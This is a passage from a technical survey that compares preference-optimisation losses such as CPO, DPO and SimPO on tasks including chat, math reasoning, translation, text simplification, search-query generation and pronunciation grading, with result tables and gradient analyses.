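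Meng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with SimPO and entered it in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In September 2024 it ranked 25th, while the original Gemma ranked 36th. The gain over the original therefore appeared in human votes as well as in GPT-4's judgements. The DPO version, which was only 0.2 points behind the SimPO version on Arena-Hard, wasn't entered.

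### Mathematics after chat training

Meng and colleagues also tested the chat models on GSM8K. None of the models had been trained specifically on mathematics with these methods, so the test mostly measures how much of their existing mathematical skill they kept. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Starting model | Before | CPO | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base with SFT | 28.1 | 33.1 | 42.2 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
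| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 40.5 | 38.7 | 36.9 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base with SFT | 46.3 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 68.7 | 67.4 | 64.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

CPO beat SimPO on all four models and DPO on three. Meng and colleagues credit the SFT term for ORPO's results, and it could also explain CPO's. But RRHF has an SFT term too, and it cut the Mistral base model's accuracy to 4.8%. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses marked good or bad and has no SFT term, raised that model's accuracy to 38.5%.

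A lower learning rate may preserve mathematical ability while reducing chat scores less than an SFT term does. Before SimPO training, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 26.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and 78.5% on GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt. SimPO with ArmoRM labels and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 53.7 but lowered the GSM8K score to 57.4%. Halving the learning rate gave 44.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 77.0% on GSM8K.

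The run with the lower learning rate kept two thirds of the chat gain and lost only 1.5 points in mathematics. Adding an SFT term at the higher rate gave a chat score of 41.4 and lost 4.6 points in mathematics. The lower learning rate looks like the better trade-off, although the mathematics tests weren't identical, since the one used for the SFT run included worked examples.

Some models need neither remedy. Gemma 2 9B scored 87.4% on GSM8K before preference training, 88.5% after DPO and 88.0% after SimPO, and its results hardly changed with the learning rate.

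### Solutions that differ by one digit

Training directly on mathematics brings a different problem. A correct and an incorrect solution can differ by only one digit, and a contrastive loss handles such pairs badly.

The text before the digit is the same in both solutions and has the same context, so its log-probability cancels out of the margin in DPO and CPO, and it gets no training signal. (In SimPO it cancels only if the two solutions have the same length.) At the digit itself, the loss raises the probability of the right digit and lowers that of the wrong one, as it should. The text after the digit is a shared ending, like those that made the preferred answer less likely in the tweet-sentiment experiment.

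A simplified calculation shows how the correct solution can lose. Let $d_w$ be the gradient for the right digit and $s$ the gradient for the text after it. Suppose that the same text after the wrong digit has the gradient $ks$, and that the gradients for the two digits and the opening text are at right angles to $s$ and to one another. Then

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_w\|^2=(k-1)\|s\|^2-\|d_w\|^2.$$

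When this is positive, a small DPO step makes the correct solution less likely. A long continuation can make $\|s\|^2$ much larger than $\|d_w\|^2$. If $\|s\|^2$ is 20 times as large, the correct solution loses probability whenever $k$ exceeds 1.05.

A value of $k$ above 1 is plausible, because the continuation makes less sense after a wrong digit and unlikely tokens tend to have larger gradients. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in Llama 3 8B in *ConfPO*. Most tokens had very small gradients, and the few with very large ones were mainly low-probability tokens.

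ConfPO uses this to choose which tokens to train on. It modifies SimPO by averaging each response's score over only the tokens whose probability is below the average for that response. In one example from the paper, the prompt asks for five numbers in descending order. The selected tokens include the wrong final answer, "1", but leave out predictable wording. The selection needs no extra model or computation. Yoon and colleagues report that several models scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard when trained with ConfPO than when trained on all tokens.

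But a token can have a large gradient without mattering to the preference. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This is 0.01 for a token at 99% and 0.9 for one at 10%, whatever the token means. In mathematics, the selection might also pick up the text after a wrong digit, because the error has made that text less likely.

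### PORT and corrupted reasoning steps

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) avoided long shared continuations by building pairs from single steps. They split the 7,473 worked solutions in the GSM8K training set into about 34,000 steps. Each prompt contains the question and the correct steps so far. The preferred response is the next correct step, and the dispreferred response is the same step with its digits replaced at random. For example, "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" becomes "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May".

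They fine-tuned Falcon2-11B on the correct steps with three passes of SFT and then trained it on the pairs with each of four methods.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.66% |
| SFT | 55.43% |
| SFT, then DPO | 58.91% |
| SFT, then IPO | 56.40% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 55.42% |
| SFT, then KTO | 54.59% |

The test has 1,319 problems, so DPO's lead is 33 problems over IPO and 46 over ORPO. Lahlou and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on the test problems, which somewhat inflates the scores. They also tuned the learning rate for DPO and used the same rate for IPO and KTO.

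PORT's ORPO result is weaker evidence about ORPO than it seems. ORPO's best run used the lowest learning rate tried, $10^{-8}$, which is 800 times lower than DPO's. A model trained at that rate hardly changes, and its accuracy was within one problem of the SFT model's. The search tried no rates between $8\times10^{-8}$ and $8\times10^{-6}$, where ORPO might have done better. PORT didn't include CPO or SimPO.

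Another experiment in the paper is similar to the one-digit case. Lahlou and colleagues extended both responses to the end of the solution, so that the same correct steps followed both the corrupted step and the original one. DPO's accuracy fell from 58.30% to 57.01%. The accuracy of SFT on the longer responses also fell, from 55.43% to 54.81%, so the shared continuation explains at most part of DPO's drop.

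Random digits worked better than more natural mistakes. When Llama-7B wrote the dispreferred steps and their digits were then corrupted as well, DPO reached 56.10%. When the smaller Gemma-2B-it wrote them, DPO reached 53.68%, which is below SFT. Using three corrupted versions of every step raised the score to 59.29%. Training on corrupted digits also raised accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, from 31.5% to 35.0%, a gain of only nine correct answers out of 254.

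This contrasts with translation, where artificially damaged translations added almost nothing to CPO. The reference model may partly explain the difference. Suppose a step has five wrong digits, each making it $e^5$ times less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, CPO's contrastive term starts the pair with a margin of 2.5 and a weight of 8%. Under DPO, every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 50%, however implausible the dispreferred response is, so DPO can learn from errors that would have little effect under CPO.

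*Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts* (Vo, Nguyen and Ha, 2026), a small study, supports the same conclusion. It paired human translations of historical manuscripts with deliberately worsened versions. DPO raised BLEU from 50.9 after SFT to 65.4. PPO and KTO, which also used a reference model, came within a point of that, so the choice of loss mattered little.

The pairs in PORT come from text that the model didn't write. Pang and colleagues instead used the model's own complete solutions, and DPO did well in that setting only with an NLL term.

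### Text simplification

Wu and colleagues tested their variant of CPO-SimPO on text simplification for language learners. Four language models simplified each text, and Qwen3-32B chose the best and worst versions according to written editing rules. This gave 7,000 training pairs for each of two styles of sentence simplification and 3,500 for each of two styles of document simplification.

The most useful comparison is with SFT on only the preferred versions. The table shows scores before training, after SFT and after preference training. SARI compares a system's edits with those of human simplifiers. LENS is a metric trained on human ratings, and Agg-LENS adapts it to documents. Agg-BERT is a related document metric that tracks coherence well.

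| Test | Qwen2.5 7B: before → SFT → preference training | Llama 3.1 8B: before → SFT → preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Turk sentences, SARI | 38.0 → 43.7 → 43.7 | 39.2 → 43.9 → 43.7 |
| ASSET sentences, LENS | 65.0 → 70.1 → 70.8 | 66.9 → 70.0 → 70.2 |
| OneStopEnglish documents, Agg-LENS | 41.6 → 50.3 → 53.7 | 47.5 → 54.6 → 53.9 |
| OneStopEnglish documents, Agg-BERT | 27.3 → 42.5 → 50.1 | 35.0 → 49.6 → 51.5 |
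| Newsela documents, Agg-LENS | 33.7 → 50.5 → 50.7 | 34.7 → 51.7 → 52.6 |
| Newsela documents, Agg-BERT | 20.6 → 51.5 → 52.0 | 25.1 → 51.9 → 55.6 |

Imitating the preferred versions produced nearly all of the improvement on sentences and most of it on documents. This is to be expected, since the behaviour-cloning term dominates the loss at the settings used. The dispreferred versions helped most with Qwen on the OneStopEnglish documents.

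Part of the advantage on documents may come from a difference in how the models generated text. The preference-trained models always picked the most likely next token, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled from the document-level SFT models because they tended to repeat themselves otherwise. Preference training may have stopped the repetition, which would be a benefit, but the different generation methods make the scores harder to compare.

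The choice of training text mattered more than the loss. Llama scored 35.4 on Turk after SFT on about 2,000 human simplifications, which was lower than before fine-tuning, and 43.9 after SFT on the versions that Qwen3-32B preferred. GPT-5 scored 42.2 with examples in its prompt. These are all automatic scores, and Wu and colleagues leave a thorough human evaluation to future work.

### Search queries

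A search engine often uses a second model, a reranker, to put the best documents first. Training a reranker requires queries paired with relevant documents, and a language model can write the queries. *InPars+* (Krastev, Hamar and colleagues, 2025) used CPO to improve Llama 3.1 8B at writing them.

They took 100,000 examples from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. Each example had one query written by a human, one by Llama 3.1 8B and one by a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They chose the preferred and dispreferred queries using an automatic score based half on similarity of meaning and half on shared words. The trained model then wrote queries for four other collections, and they trained a separate reranker on each set. The table gives the rerankers' nDCG@10, which is 1 when the first ten results are in the best possible order.

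| Query writer | TREC-COVID | NFCorpus | ArguAna | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.845 | 0.380 | 0.126 | 0.759 |
| The same, after CPO | 0.778 | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning before each query | 0.856 | 0.390 | 0.368 | 0.786 |
| The same, after CPO | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.417 | 0.761 |

CPO made the results worse in five of the eight comparisons. It raised the average slightly with both kinds of prompt, but only because of ArguAna, where the task is to find counterarguments. Asking the model to reason first helped on all four collections and required no preference training.

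Krastev and colleagues' best average, 0.622, came from CPO with prompts tailored to each collection. They don't report results for the original Llama with those prompts, so the score may be due to the prompts rather than CPO. They also don't compare CPO with DPO or SFT.

The trained model wrote queries with higher automatic scores, sometimes by copying the document. In one example, the copy scored 99.6 out of 100 and the human query scored 36.1. Krastev and colleagues capped the scores of training queries to discourage copying. The behaviour-cloning term doesn't prevent copying, because it trains the model to imitate whichever query scores higher.

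### Pronunciation scores

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment*, trained Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes both speech and text, to grade spoken English. They used a public dataset of 5,000 recordings from 250 native Chinese speakers, with half the recordings for training and half for testing. Five experts graded each recording. The model outputs a list of scores for the sentence, its words and its individual sounds.

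Wang and colleagues made artificial preference pairs by raising or lowering a score by 2 to 4 points and adjusting any other scores that depended on it. Training with SimPO alone sometimes made the model depart from the prompt's instructions, so they added the ordinary SFT loss with a weight of 0.1. They don't say how often this happened.

Their settings suggest a cause. SimPO averages over the whole response, but the two responses in a pair share almost all their tokens. In a 100-token list with one changed score, making the right score $e^{10}$ times as likely as the wrong one increases the lead in average log-probability by only 0.1. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, the pair's weight stays at about 0.51. The contrastive loss therefore keeps updating the model at nearly full strength long after it has learned the pair, and some of those updates can change the format.

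With the SFT loss added, the results were about the same as for ordinary fine-tuning. The correlation with the experts' grades for the total sentence score was 0.72 with both methods. For fluency it was 0.74 with fine-tuning and 0.73 with the added SFT loss, and for the total word score it was 0.52 and 0.53 respectively. If the program averages the SFT loss over tokens, as most do, that loss supplies about two thirds of the push to raise the preferred response's probability, so near-identical results are unsurprising.

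### Comparison across tasks

| Task | Source of the pairs | Methods compared | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (Xu and colleagues) | Human, GPT-4 and own translations, ranked by metrics | SFT, DPO, CPO | CPO |
| Chat (Meng and colleagues) | Answers from many models or the model itself, ranked by AI | CPO, ORPO, DPO, SimPO | SimPO on length-corrected scores |
| Mathematics after chat training (Meng and colleagues) | The same | CPO, ORPO, DPO, SimPO | ORPO or CPO on three of four models |
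| Mathematics, single steps (Lahlou and colleagues) | Human solutions with corrupted digits | DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO | DPO |
| Mathematics, whole solutions (Pang and colleagues) | Own solutions, checked against the answer | SFT, DPO, DPO with an NLL term | DPO with an NLL term |
| Manuscript translation (Vo and colleagues) | Human translations and worsened versions | PPO, DPO, KTO | DPO on most measures, by a small margin |
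| Text simplification (Wu and colleagues) | Versions from four models, ranked by AI | SFT, CPO-SimPO variant | About level on sentences, the variant on most document tests |
| Search queries (Krastev and colleagues) | Human and model queries, ranked by an automatic score | No training, CPO | No consistent winner |
| Pronunciation scores (Wang and colleagues) | Simulated scoring errors | SFT, SimPO with an SFT term | About level |

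Chat probably differs from translation mainly in how much the length of a response can vary. The source sentence largely fixes the length of a translation, so CPO loses little by scoring responses with total log-probability. A chat answer can be almost any length, and CPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were longer than DPO's for all four models. SimPO addresses this directly by scoring responses with the average log-probability per token.

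How much imitation helps depends partly on how many answers are acceptable. Likelihood displacement tends to do more harm in mathematics than in chat, so the SFT term usually helps in mathematics. PORT is a partial exception, since DPO did well there without an SFT term. But PORT's responses were single steps, and the model had already seen the correct ones three times during SFT.

How researchers build the preference pairs can matter as much as the task. Plain DPO coped with artificial errors in two studies, while CPO gained almost nothing from them in translation. No study has run both losses on the same corrupted data, so the reference model's role in this difference is unknown.
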